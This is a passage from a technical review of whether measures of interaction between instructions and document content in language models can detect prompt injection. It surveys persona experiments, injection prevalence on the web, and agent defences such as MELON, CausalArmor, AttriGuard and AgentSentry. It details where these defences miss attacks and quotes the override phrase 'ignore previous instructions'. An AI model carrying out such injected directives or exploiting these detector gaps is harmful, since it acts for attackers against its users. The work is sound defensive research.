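When the experimenters removed the A–B interaction at layer 15, the three-way interaction no longer surged at layer 18, so the second stage depended on the first. They also replaced the average vector for one gap with the average for another, such as one four months longer. Around layers 15 to 17, this raised the model's score for the month that would be correct with the new gap, which showed that the model was using the interaction's encoding of the gap. Vectors taken from prompts about hours of the day also restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the A–B interaction from the month prompts.

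The same sequence appeared in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and in puzzles about weekdays and musical notes. The change was spread over more layers in the Gemma models.

The model organises the B–C and C–A interactions neatly by gap even though it doesn't use them. Having several months in a prompt seems to be enough to produce this pattern. In one control, the prompt listed three talks in different months and asked for the month of the second. The answer didn't depend on the gaps between the months, but the pairwise interactions, though small, were still organised by gap.

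The unused interactions were also smaller in the main experiment. The vectors had a length of about 3.3 for A–B, 1.2 for B–C and 1.7 for C–A at layer 15 in one version of the prompts, averaged over the non-zero gaps. So the removal tests are good evidence that a well-organised interaction can be unused, but they don't show whether a large one can be.

### Persona and task

*As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) tested larger interactions, using prompts that ask a model to do a task as a certain persona. The first set crossed four personas, including Warren Buffett and Yoda, with three tasks, including writing a haiku about Monday mornings. For each pair, Xu ran four prompts, which combined either the persona or a neutral one ("a thoughtful person") with either the task or a neutral one (giving advice on a difficult decision).

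Write P and T for the persona and task, P₀ and T₀ for the neutral versions, and h for an activation. The additive prediction for the full prompt is

ĥ(P, T) = h(P, T₀) + h(P₀, T) − h(P₀, T₀)

The interaction is h(P, T) − ĥ(P, T), which is the four-cell comparison applied to vectors. Xu measures effects from a neutral baseline, so the interaction depends on which neutral persona and task one picks. Arora and colleagues instead measure effects from the average of all prompts.

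Xu replaced the true activation at a single layer and token with the additive prediction, then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next ten tokens moved from those of the unmodified model. The measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Xu treats 0.1 as a reference level for "essentially clean" output. The table gives medians for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters.

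| Token | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First generated token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second generated token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

The median for the last prompt token reached 1.371 by layer 18. Divergence was also low in the early and middle layers of two small Qwen models and higher in later layers. Xu found the same pattern with a larger set of 48 pairs with longer personas, run on Gemma and one of the Qwen models.

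The interaction was often long even where dropping it caused little divergence. For the second generated token at layer 14, the change from the neutral prompt to the full one had a median cosine of 0.898 with the predicted change, an angle of about 26 degrees. At that angle, the interaction must be at least 44% as long as the true change, because no vector in the predicted direction comes closer to the true change than that. Yet dropping the interaction gave a median divergence of only 0.060. Xu suggests, but did not test, that the next layer may shrink the difference when it normalises the activation.

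A low divergence could also mean that the model hardly depends on that activation. Xu's test of longer replies suggests this is a serious possibility. The test covered 24 persona-task pairs and counted replies containing at least one word or phrase typical of the persona, such as "redundancy" for a software engineer. All the interventions were on the last prompt token at layer 14.

| Condition | Replies with a typical word or phrase |
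| --- | --- |
| Full prompt, unmodified | 16 of 24 |
| Interaction dropped | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| Persona text deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 |

The persona matters, because deleting its text removed nearly all the typical words. But subtracting its effect from this one activation did no more damage than dropping the interaction, and the model could still read the persona text at later tokens. The result therefore shows that the model can do without the interaction at that site, but not that the persona and task combine additively in the model as a whole. A control like the mean-only baseline would help. If inserting the neutral prompt's activation caused a much larger divergence than inserting the additive prediction, the additive part would matter at that site.

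Xu also tried to replace the persona text with inserted activations. With a neutral persona in the prompt, the median divergence from the full prompt's output was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at layer 14 reduced it only to 2.84, and inserting the true activation from the full prompt reduced it to 2.64. Additive predictions inserted at three to nine layers gave values between 2.81 and 3.04. Since even the true activation reduced the divergence by only 13%, the interaction missing from the prediction can't be the main reason for the failure. Most of the persona's influence must reach the reply through other tokens. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) likewise finds that a model's representation of its task can fade and reactivate from one token to the next.

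### Size and use

A component that accounts for little of the variance in a model's activations can matter as much to its output as one that accounts for a lot. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for only about 5%. The gap arose partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and it narrowed when the complex property was trained first. Exclusive-or, the purest kind of interaction, is one of the paper's examples of a nonlinear function that a network can represent in several ways. A small interaction share in the activations is therefore weak evidence that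 the model isn't combining its inputs.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also concludes that explained variance and effects on behaviour need to be measured separately. The swaps in Guo and colleagues' Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition measure what the model uses more directly, because each index comes from a change in the output.

Interventions can also miss things. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave models an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by a query, in this case an adjective. They saved the activation of the instruction's final punctuation mark, ran the query again with a filler token in place of the instruction, and copied the saved activation into the filler. They measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens.

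Copying the activation at two layers together helped more than the sum of the gains from copying it at each layer alone. Someone who tested one layer at a time could therefore conclude that the model hardly used either. The uneven scale of rankings might create such an effect, but it also appeared in the logits. So if removing an interaction at one layer does no harm, the model may still use it. Removing the interaction at several layers and tokens at once, and comparing the result with removing main effects in the same way, would give stronger evidence.

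### The distance from untrusted content

None of these experiments crossed trusted instructions with untrusted content. Arora and colleagues varied three facts in a puzzle and left the request unchanged. Xu's persona and task are both trusted instructions and rarely conflict. The other decompositions used words and artificial sequences, which are even less like trusted instructions and untrusted content.

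Bigoulaeva and colleagues come closest, because they studied prompts in which the instruction and the query are separate parts with different purposes. In models with a billion parameters, they traced the strongest paths from the end of the instruction to the answer. Different instructions used similar attention components in the earliest layers and different ones later. They conclude that the instruction selects the pathways that process the query, which would be an interaction between the two. But the queries were trusted and contained no commands, and they did not measure an interaction share.

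Researchers could apply the same methods to an open model with real documents. Each run in a grid of instructions and documents gives the activations at every layer, so decomposing them needs no extra runs. The last prompt token is a convenient place to measure because every prompt has one, however long the document, and the model computes its activation before sampling the reply.

Removing the whole instruction–content interaction would be too crude, since a model also needs it to answer ordinary questions about a document. The experimenter could instead run each pairing with and without an injected command, and treat the injection as a third input. That doubles the number of runs, but it separates the terms that involve the injection from those the model needs for its normal work. Removing each group of terms in turn would then test which ones make the model obey the command. (Tracing the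 command to particular words in a live prompt is a different problem.)

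## Does a large interaction share mean prompt injection?

A large interaction share is poor evidence of prompt injection, because harmless tasks can have shares of up to 100%. A small share is also poor evidence that a model is safe, since an attack that works under every instruction can have a share of zero. Simple models of each case show how these shares arise.

### Harmless tasks with high shares

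Suppose a translation service handles ten words and ten target languages, and every combination is equally likely. The output score is 1 if the reply is "chien" and 0 otherwise. A correct translator scores 1 only when the instruction asks for French and the content is "dog".

Let a be the probability that the instruction meets its condition (asking for French) and b the probability that the content meets its own (being "dog"). The score is 1 with probability ab, so its variance is ab(1 − ab). Functional ANOVA splits this into

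Var(f_I) = a(1 − a)b²

Var(f_C) = a²b(1 − b)

Var(f_IC) = a(1 − a)b(1 − b)

and dividing the last line by the total gives

interaction share = (1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

With a and b both equal to 1/10, the share is 0.81/0.99, or 82%, for a translator that nobody has attacked.

Filtering emails can produce an interaction share of 100% without any prompt injection. Suppose each instruction says to keep emails on one of ten topics, each email covers one topic, and the score is 1 if the model keeps the email. The model keeps a tenth of the emails for each instruction, and it keeps each email for a tenth of the instructions. Both main effects are therefore zero, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance, as it did for the questions about Lisbon and Oslo.

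Agents carry out tasks in many steps and often have to combine a request with what they find along the way. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from 89 command-line tasks. They removed a necessary detail from each request and put it next to an irrelevant directive in a file or program output that the agent was likely to read. In one task, the agent has to recover data from a damaged database. The missing detail explains the damage, and the irrelevant directive is to save the version number of the operating system's kernel.

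GPT-5.5 solved 85% of the tasks in which it saw the cue, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 77% (counting only tasks that each could solve with the full request). But GPT-5.5 also carried out 73% of the irrelevant directives it saw, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both agents need a strong interaction between request and file to solve these tasks, so a large interaction share for task success wouldn't show which agent is more likely to carry out irrelevant directives.

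Suppressing the interaction is also unsafe. One defence, SIC, uses a second language model to clean the text that an agent reads. With GPT-5.4 mini, SIC cut the rate of irrelevant actions from 65% to 3%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1% because SIC removed the cues as well.

### Successful attacks with low shares

Suppose an injected sentence makes a model email a file to the attacker, whatever the user asked for. Let Z be 1 if the content contains the sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and let the score f be 1 if the model sends the file and 0 if it doesn't. Then f = Z. The score depends only on the content, so the content accounts for all the variance and the interaction share is zero.

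Other attacks work only under susceptible instructions. An injection might succeed when the user asks the model to deal with an email but not when the user asks for a translation. The formula for the translator applies here too, with a as the proportion of susceptible instructions and b as the proportion of contents with the injection, which we can call e. If half the instructions are susceptible, the share is

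(1 − e) / (2 − e)

This share is one-third when half the contents have the injection and approaches one-half as e becomes small. For other values of a, it approaches 1 − a. The next table assumes that one content in 1,000 has the injection.

| Susceptible instructions | Interaction share | Successful attacks per million prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 10% | 900 |
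| 100% | 0% | 1,000 |

The share falls as the attack becomes more effective. Someone who ranked four models by this number would put the most vulnerable one last.

The interaction share can also be high when the total variance is tiny. When half the instructions are susceptible, the total variance is 0.0005, and about one four-cell comparison in 1,000 differs from zero. Estimating the interaction variance with a standard error of 10% would take about 400,000 model calls on randomly drawn prompts.

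Mavali and colleagues found that susceptibility to prompt injection depends on how well a directive fits the task. MiniMax-M2.7 executed 12% of directives unrelated to the task or its surroundings, 32% of those that matched only the surroundings, and 50% of those written to fit the task. These rates give a rough interaction share for a case with two tasks and two directives, each written for one of the tasks. If the model executes a directive 50% of the time under its own task and 12% of the time under the other, and half the files contain no directive, the interaction accounts for 43% of the variance in execution rates and the content for the rest. The 12% is borrowed from the unrelated directives, because Mavali and colleagues did not test directives written for one task under another. If an agent executed every directive under both tasks, the interaction would account for none of the variance.

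### An override measured on the original task

The score can instead measure the user's task, such as the mark a model gives a CV. Hold the rest of the document fixed, and let u(I) be the mark under instruction I when there is no injection. A complete override replaces it with a mark g that is the same for every instruction:

f = (1 − Z)u(I) + Zg

The injection is present with probability e, independently of the instruction. Let U and v be the mean and variance of u(I). The mean score is (1 − e)U + eg, and subtracting it from the average for each instruction and for each value of Z gives the main effects:

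f_I = (1 − e)(u(I) − U)

f_C = (Z − e)(g − U)

Subtracting the mean and both main effects from f leaves

f_IC = −(Z − e)(u(I) − U)

Since Z has a variance of e(1 − e), the three variances are

Var(f_I) = (1 − e)²v

Var(f_C) = e(1 − e)(g − U)²

Var(f_IC) = e(1 − e)v

The two terms that involve the instruction add up to (1 − e)v, and the interaction is a fraction e of that sum. The interaction is therefore 0.1% of the instruction-related variance if one document in 1,000 contains an override, and 50% if half the documents contain the same override, even though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases.

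The interaction's share of the total variance can't exceed e, and it can be much lower because the attack also shifts the average mark. Suppose a CV gets 8 under a lenient instruction and 6 under a strict one, and an injection forces a 10 under both. Then U is 7 and v is 1. Even if half the CVs contain the injection, the interaction share is only 9%, because the jump to 10 makes the content's main effect much larger than the interaction.

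### How rare are injections?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. This is a lower bound, since the search could miss injections that were disguised, in images or in other languages.

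The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate, 8%, was for small models reading plain text, a format that removes the signs that a sentence was hidden from human readers. Multiplying the 1.6% by the 8 pages per million gives an estimate of roughly one successful override per 8 million pages. This estimate is very rough, because agents don't visit pages at random and most do more than write summaries.

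Other channels can have much higher rates. In the résumé study by Zhang and colleagues, just under one résumé in 1,000 had an injection in the narrow sense, about a hundred times the rate for web pages. Rates also change over time. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) found 32% more malicious injections in a February 2026 web archive than in one from November 2025, though most were unsophisticated.

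Injections are far more common in test sets. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors, uses sets in which 28%, 42% and 67% of the items contain injections. If every injection were a complete override, the interaction would make up the same percentages of the instruction-related variance in those sets, but less than 0.1% for the résumés and 0.0008% for the web pages.

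Rarity is a problem for ordinary detectors as well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated that an alarm from their strongest detector would be correct 89% of the time when one input in ten was an injection, but 7% of the time when one in 1,000 was. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the ranking of detectors also changed with the test set. Fine-tuned neural networks did best overall, but a simple model based on word frequencies was competitive when the harmless examples resembled attacks.

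### The same problem in genetics

Geneticists have long argued about a similar question, whether a small interaction share means that genes rarely interact. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) studies a model with two genes, each with two variants. The trait is high for some pure combinations, low for others and intermediate for mixed ones, so the effect of one gene depends entirely on the other. When all the variants are equally common, the interaction accounts for 100% of the genetic variance. When one variant of each gene has a frequency of 10%, it accounts for only 12%, although the genes affect the trait in the same way.

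Hill and colleagues conclude that interactions between genes are unlikely to produce much interaction variance in a population. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, accept the calculation but object to treating a small interaction variance as evidence that interactions are unimportant. The usual method fits additive effects first and leaves only the remainder for interactions. Huang and Mackay instead fitted interactions first in data on human height, using a component built from randomly chosen pairs of genetic markers. This component explained more of the variance than the additive component did in the usual analysis. They conclude that neither result shows how the genes work.

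The algebra carries over to prompts, except that attackers set the frequencies.

### Dilution, cancellation and additive influence

The override model so far has had no ordinary variation between documents. To include it, let v be the variance of the instruction's main effect among clean prompts and w the variance of the ordinary instruction-content interaction. If injections are independent of both the instruction and the surrounding document, and each one forces the same score, the interaction variance becomes

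(1 − e)(w + ev)

The factor 1 − e appears because an override also destroys the useful interaction in the prompts it affects.

In the worked budget from the section on model calls, v was 1.1 and w was 0.48. Overriding one prompt in 1,000 would raise the interaction variance from 0.48 to 0.4806. The experiment's margin of error was 0.10, more than 150 times this change.

An analyst can also miss an interaction by averaging over injections that have opposite effects. For example, in a set of web pages about headphones, half might contain an injection promoting brand A and half an injection promoting brand B. The score is the log-odds that the model recommends A. When the user asks for a recommendation, the injections for A raise the score by 3 and those for B lower it by 3. When the user asks for a translation, neither has any effect. An analyst who labels all these pages "injected" and compares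 their average score with that of clean pages will find no difference under either instruction, and so no interaction.

Four-cell comparisons on individual pages, each with and without its injection, give +3 or −3. These values cancel to zero when averaged, but squaring them first preserves the effect. Functional ANOVA avoids this cancellation if each page remains a separate content, but not if the pages are grouped into just "clean" and "injected".

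A third possibility is that influence builds up additively. Suppose a model has log-odds of −4 for choosing a certain product, and ten phrases on a page each add 0.6 under every instruction. The probability of choosing the product rises from 2% to 88%, but the interaction in log-odds is zero. *Model Hypnosis* found that irrelevant details can have nearly additive effects.

False information can also change an agent's choice without any interaction. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an agent that reads a false claim about a competing product before choosing which software to install. The claim contains no instruction for a defence to find, and the agent still pursues the user's goal, so this isn't prompt injection in the narrow sense. There is no interaction if the claim lowers the log-odds of choosing the competing product by the same amount under every instruction.

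### Clean baselines and targeted scores

A defender could reply that the interaction share is useful only when compared with a baseline from clean prompts. If a translator normally has a share of 82%, then 82% is no cause for alarm, but a sudden change might be. This answers the objection that harmless tasks have high shares, provided that the clean prompts contain no injections and the mix of tasks stays the same.

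Even so, it is hard to predict whether an injection will raise or lower the interaction share. In the worked budget, the share was 14%. If an injection overrides half the prompts and forces a mark equal to the clean average, the share rises to 30%. If it forces a mark three points higher, the share falls to 13%, because the content's main effect grows. A defender watching for an increase would miss the second attack, even though the attacker controls half the results.

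When a task relies heavily on interaction, an attack usually lowers the interaction share. In the Lisbon and Oslo table, the share drops from 100% to 67% if half the prompts contain an injection that forces a confident "yes" (log-odds of 3). Attacks that add the same amount under every instruction don't change the interaction variance, and rare attacks barely change it.

The other fix is to score whether the model does what the attacker wants, such as sending a file to an unknown address, instead of how well it does the user's task. If the model never does this on clean prompts, ordinary variation no longer dilutes the interaction share. But the share still falls as more instructions become susceptible to the attack, and it is zero for an attack that always works. How often the model takes the attacker's action is a more direct warning, and measuring it requires no decomposition.

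The score again includes a harmless interaction if users sometimes ask for the action themselves, for example by telling a model to carry out a document's instructions.

The defender also has to know what the attacker wants. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections from their web archive and two further sources into 363 templates, which included requests for random numbers, a story, praise of a product, and secrets. The 54 most common templates covered 95% of the injections, so a short list of target actions could catch many crude attacks, but 144 templates appeared only once. The score also has to record what the model did rather than whether it identified the attack, because in six runs a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

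In a controlled test, the injection can be treated as a third input, and its total index is a better measure than the interaction share. The total index includes the injection's main effect, so an attack that works under every instruction counts in full. When the score is whether the model takes the attacker's action, the index is close to 100% for all four rows of the table on susceptible instructions. The rate of the action measures how often the attack succeeds.

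The total index still depends on how many prompts contain injections, and the experimenter has to know which ones do. Labelling real traffic takes work. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of the 27,860 phrases that matched their search in the web archive, and Google found that most simple matches came from harmless text, such as articles about prompt injection.

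## Can these methods flag a single suspicious prompt?

A Sobol index can't flag a single prompt, because one instruction paired with one piece of content has no variance. But a defender can pair the suspicious content with other instructions and check whether the output still changes with the instruction, which it won't if the content contains a complete override.

For a fixed content C, let the local instruction sensitivity be the variance of the score over instructions:

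L(C) = Var[f(I, C) | C]

With C fixed, the mean and the content's main effect are constants, so only f_I and f_IC contribute:

L(C) = Var(f_I) + Var[f_IC | C] + 2 Cov[f_I, f_IC | C]

Averaging over contents removes the covariance, because f_IC averages zero over contents for every instruction. This leaves

E[L(C)] = Var(f_I) + Var(f_IC)

which is the instruction's total index multiplied by the total variance. In the override model of the previous section, L(C) is v for a clean document and zero for an overridden one, however rare overrides are.

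In the summarise/translate table, the score was the log-odds that the reply recommends the attacker's site. The model hardly ever recommends the site with the clean document, so L(C) is 0 for that document and 4 for the injected one, the opposite of what a detector needs. A better score is 1 if a run proposes the same action as the live run and 0 otherwise. If the score stays at 1 under unrelated instructions, the content is probably driving the action.

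Each alternative instruction requires one extra model call, or several if replies vary by chance. An agent needs the check at every step, so three alternatives over ten steps add 30 calls. However, using several alternatives reduces coincidental false alarms. If each had an independent 10% chance of producing the same action on a harmless prompt, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time.

Many false alarms occur because harmless content calls for the same action under every instruction. For example, an unreadable CV leads to a request for a new copy whatever the scoring instruction. The test also misses injections that work only under some instructions, because the action then depends on the instruction.

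### Masked re-execution

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a defence on this idea with a single alternative instruction. At each step, MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request masked, putting in its place a neutral request to summarise the retrieved content and carry out any instructions in it. If a tool call in the original run closely matches one from any masked run so far, MELON stops the agent.

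The match matters because an injection that fails to influence the agent can still trigger a tool call in the masked run. Stopping the agent then would interrupt the user's task for no benefit.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks with GPT-4o. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these cases real security risks, since an attacker could edit the list. But the test can't distinguish an edited list from the one the user intended.

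Of 66 attacks that got past MELON, 73% achieved their aim through the text of the reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON can't detect these because it compares only tool calls.

One proposed extension uses many neutral requests. Zhu and colleagues prove that its error rate falls exponentially with the number of requests, assuming that harmless actions rarely match the masked runs. That assumption may fail for a to-do list under every neutral request, in which case adding more requests won't help.

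### Leave-one-out scores

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove the user's request and the untrusted content in turn. Their score is the log-probability of the action that the agent has just proposed. CausalArmor runs the check only for sensitive actions, such as sending a message. With one piece of content, and ∅ for a removed part, the two leave-one-out scores are

Δ_I = f(I, C) − f(∅, C)

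Δ_C = f(I, C) − f(I, ∅)

CausalArmor divides Δ_C and Δ_I by the number of tokens in the action. By default, it flags the content if Δ_C is larger than Δ_I. A second language model then removes instructions from the flagged content, and CausalArmor blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading that content. Finally, the agent chooses an action again.

The full prompt and the two removals fill three of the four cells that InterSHAP uses. A run with both parts removed would fill the fourth and supply the interaction, but CausalArmor's rule doesn't need it, because

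Δ_C − Δ_I = f(∅, C) − f(I, ∅)

The interaction contributes equally to both leave-one-out scores, so it cancels when the rule compares them. The rule therefore flags the content if the content alone makes the action more likely than the instruction alone does. This comparison is sensible because ordinary work also produces interactions.

Some invented log-probabilities show where the rule succeeds and fails.

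| Proposed action | Both parts | Content only | Instruction only | Neither | Δ_I | Δ_C | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email a summary to someone the user named | −0.1 | −6 | −1.1 | −7 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pay an invoice at the user's request | −0.1 | −5 | −9 | −10 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Obey an injection that works under any instruction | −0.1 | −0.1 | −9 | −9 | 0 | 8.9 | 0 |

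The rule correctly passes the summary and flags the injection. But it also flags the harmless invoice, because the agent can't guess the account number without reading the invoice. Adding the fourth run wouldn't help, since the interaction is larger for the invoice than for the injection.

No rule based only on these four numbers can always be right. Suppose an injected email asks for a payment, and the agent obeys only when the user has asked it to deal with the inbox. That attack could produce the same numbers as the invoice. The two cases differ in whether the user authorised the payment, and the log-probabilities don't contain that information.

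CausalArmor has to score n + 2 versions of a prompt that contains n pieces of content. Commercial services often don't provide the necessary probabilities, so CausalArmor estimates them with a smaller open model, which can score all the versions in one batch. Kim and colleagues leave to future work any effects that appear only when several pieces of content change together.

### Weakening the content

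*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to avoid the invoice problem. A language model rewrites the content so that it keeps its facts but reads less like a command. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and "You should send the report" into a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent.

AttriGuard then runs the agent again with the rewritten content, keeping the user's request and the agent's earlier actions the same. A tool call goes ahead only if an equivalent call appears in this second run. If the call uses the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether it still fits the request. The rewriting keeps account numbers, so a payment that the user asked for should also appear in the second run.

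Stronger rewriting stopped more attacks in a test with GPT-4.1 mini. When AttriGuard only converted structured data into sentences, 12% of attacks succeeded, and none did when it also removed direct address. Having the agent always work from the rewritten content also stopped every attack, but the share of harmless tasks the agent solved fell from 71% to 62%. AttriGuard therefore uses the rewritten version only for checking.

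In testing AttriGuard, He and colleagues left out attacks that work purely through text and tasks in which the user lets untrusted content decide everything. These two categories account for all of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o and most of the missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, so the results don't show that AttriGuard handles such cases any better than MELON.

### All four cells

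*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that can run all four combinations of instruction and content. The alternative instruction is an audit question about whether the content is meant to control the agent. The alternative content is the same text without the passages the audit identified. A run scores 1 if it proposes the same action as the live run.

Zhang and colleagues swap the instruction and measure the effect, once with the original content and once with the cleaned version. The difference between the two effects is the four-cell interaction, although they don't calculate it.

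In their example, a user asks an agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contains an injected command to read and forward the user's email. The agent first proposes looking up a contact, then creating the lunch event. Both actions still appear when the content is cleaned, but not when the audit question replaces the request, so the interaction for each is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. Next, the agent proposes reading the unread email. This action appears only with the original request and original content, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

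The interaction identifies the attack in this example, but it adds nothing to a simpler measure, the effect of cleaning the content under the user's own request. The two are equal at every step because both audit runs score zero. AgentSentry's alarm here relies on that effect and the command that the audit found.

### What is an empty instruction?

There is no obvious way to remove the instruction when running a model. If the defender deletes the request, the model may treat a command in the content as its only task, or it may imitate the tool calls already in the conversation. In a test of MELON on its most successful attack against GPT-4o, 2.7% of attempts succeeded when the experimenters deleted the request and 0.95% when they replaced it with the neutral one. Other replacements, such as a request to check grammar or translate, gave rates between 0.95% and 1.4%.

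The interaction can depend much more on this choice. For example, an agent might obey an injection under any ordinary instruction. If MELON's neutral request replaces the user's, the agent still takes the action, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. If an audit question replaces it, the agent may report the same injected command instead of obeying it, and the interaction becomes 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

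Averaging over ordinary instructions, as functional ANOVA does, has a clearer meaning than removing the instruction but takes more model calls. Removing both parts produces an even stranger cell, because without a request or an invoice, a payment to one particular account may have a very small probability. On a log scale, that cell could dominate the interaction.

### Benchmark results

Each team tested its defence on AgentDojo. The table shows results for one model per team, before and after adding the defence. Attack success is an average over three or four types of attack.

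| Defence | Tested by | Model | Attack success | Harmless tasks solved | Cost relative to no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MELON | Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80% → 68% | About 2 times the calls |
| CausalArmor | Kim and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% → 0.1% | 93% → 87% | 1.2 times the running time |
| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 58% → 67% | 2.8 times the running time (under attack) |
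| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 86% → 80% | 2.2 times the running time |

The increase in tasks solved with AttriGuard didn't carry over to Llama 3.3 70B, where the share solved fell from 60% to 54%. CausalArmor adds the least time because it scores an existing action and rewrites content only after an alarm.

The AgentSentry paper also compared all four defences on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. It counted any intervention on a harmless task as a false alarm.

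| Defence | Attack success | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MELON | 1–2% | 14–24% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2–5% |

This comparison comes from the developers of the defence that did best. The results also depend on the set-up: MELON's false-alarm rate with GPT-4o was 24% here but 9% in its own paper. CausalArmor's false alarms are less disruptive than the table suggests, because it rewrites content and lets the task continue. Models using it still solved 68% to 71% of harmless tasks, compared with 72% to 86% without a defence.

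If one task in 1,000 contained an injection, even AgentSentry's lowest false-alarm rate of 2% would produce about 20 false alarms for every real attack. AgentSentry did worse on a set of longer tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and it intervened on 9 of 96 harmless tasks. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence generally succeed more often than the attacks in fixed benchmarks do.

### Moving a command from one part to the other

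All these tests keep the instruction and the content in their places, but the separation score from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* requires moving a sentence between them. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) apply this score to 9,160 pairs of instructions and contents. They add an unrelated request, called a probe, to the instruction in one run and to the content in another. A model gets a high score if it carries out the probe when it is in the instruction but not when it is in the content.

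An interaction share can't distinguish a model that obeys only the instruction from one that obeys only the document. In the file-forwarding example, both have a share of zero. The separation test distinguishes them by comparing the cell where only the instruction contains the request with the cell where only the document does.

The difference between these two cells is the effect of the request in the instruction minus its effect in the document. The interaction cancels, as it does in CausalArmor's rule.

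ASIDE changes the model's design by rotating the vectors that represent the content's tokens, so the model can distinguish them from the instruction's tokens from the first layer onwards. In models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the rotation raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary models with the same training. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark but only from 45% to 36% on another, so better separation on harmless probes doesn't guarantee resistance to injections.

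### Recognising a command and acting on it

For an open model, a detector could check the activations to see whether the model represents a sentence as a command to follow or as text to process. This needs no alternative instructions. But Yu, Xing and colleagues found in their tracing study *Readable Before Actionable* (October 2026) that this distinction can be readable at layers where changing it has little effect on the model's choices.

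In one experiment, the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", appeared in some prompts as a request to execute and in others as part of a note to summarise. A simple classifier was trained to predict the command's role from the model's activations. In tests on pairs of prompts, one of each kind, it ranked the two correctly 92% of the time in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though the link between role and quotation marks was reversed from training. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, did no better than chance.

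An experiment on actions used 100 pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. It took the part of the weather prompt's activation that lies along the direction separating commands from data, and copied it into the calculator prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, this never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the test shows that tool choice is sensitive to this direction, but not that the direction normally determines whether the model follows an instruction.

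For attacks from AgentDojo's Slack tasks, editing activations along the same direction left the success rate near its original 35%. Editing along a direction calculated from earlier successful and failed attacks reduced it to 21%. Directions calculated this way worked poorly on content from other sources, such as stored memories.

The original direction did carry some information about which attacks succeeded. Yu and colleagues applied it to 192 runs, half of them hijacked. At layers 4 to 8 it was close to chance, but at layer 24 a hijacked run scored higher than a resisted one 84% of the time. That is too weak to detect successful attacks reliably when they are rare.
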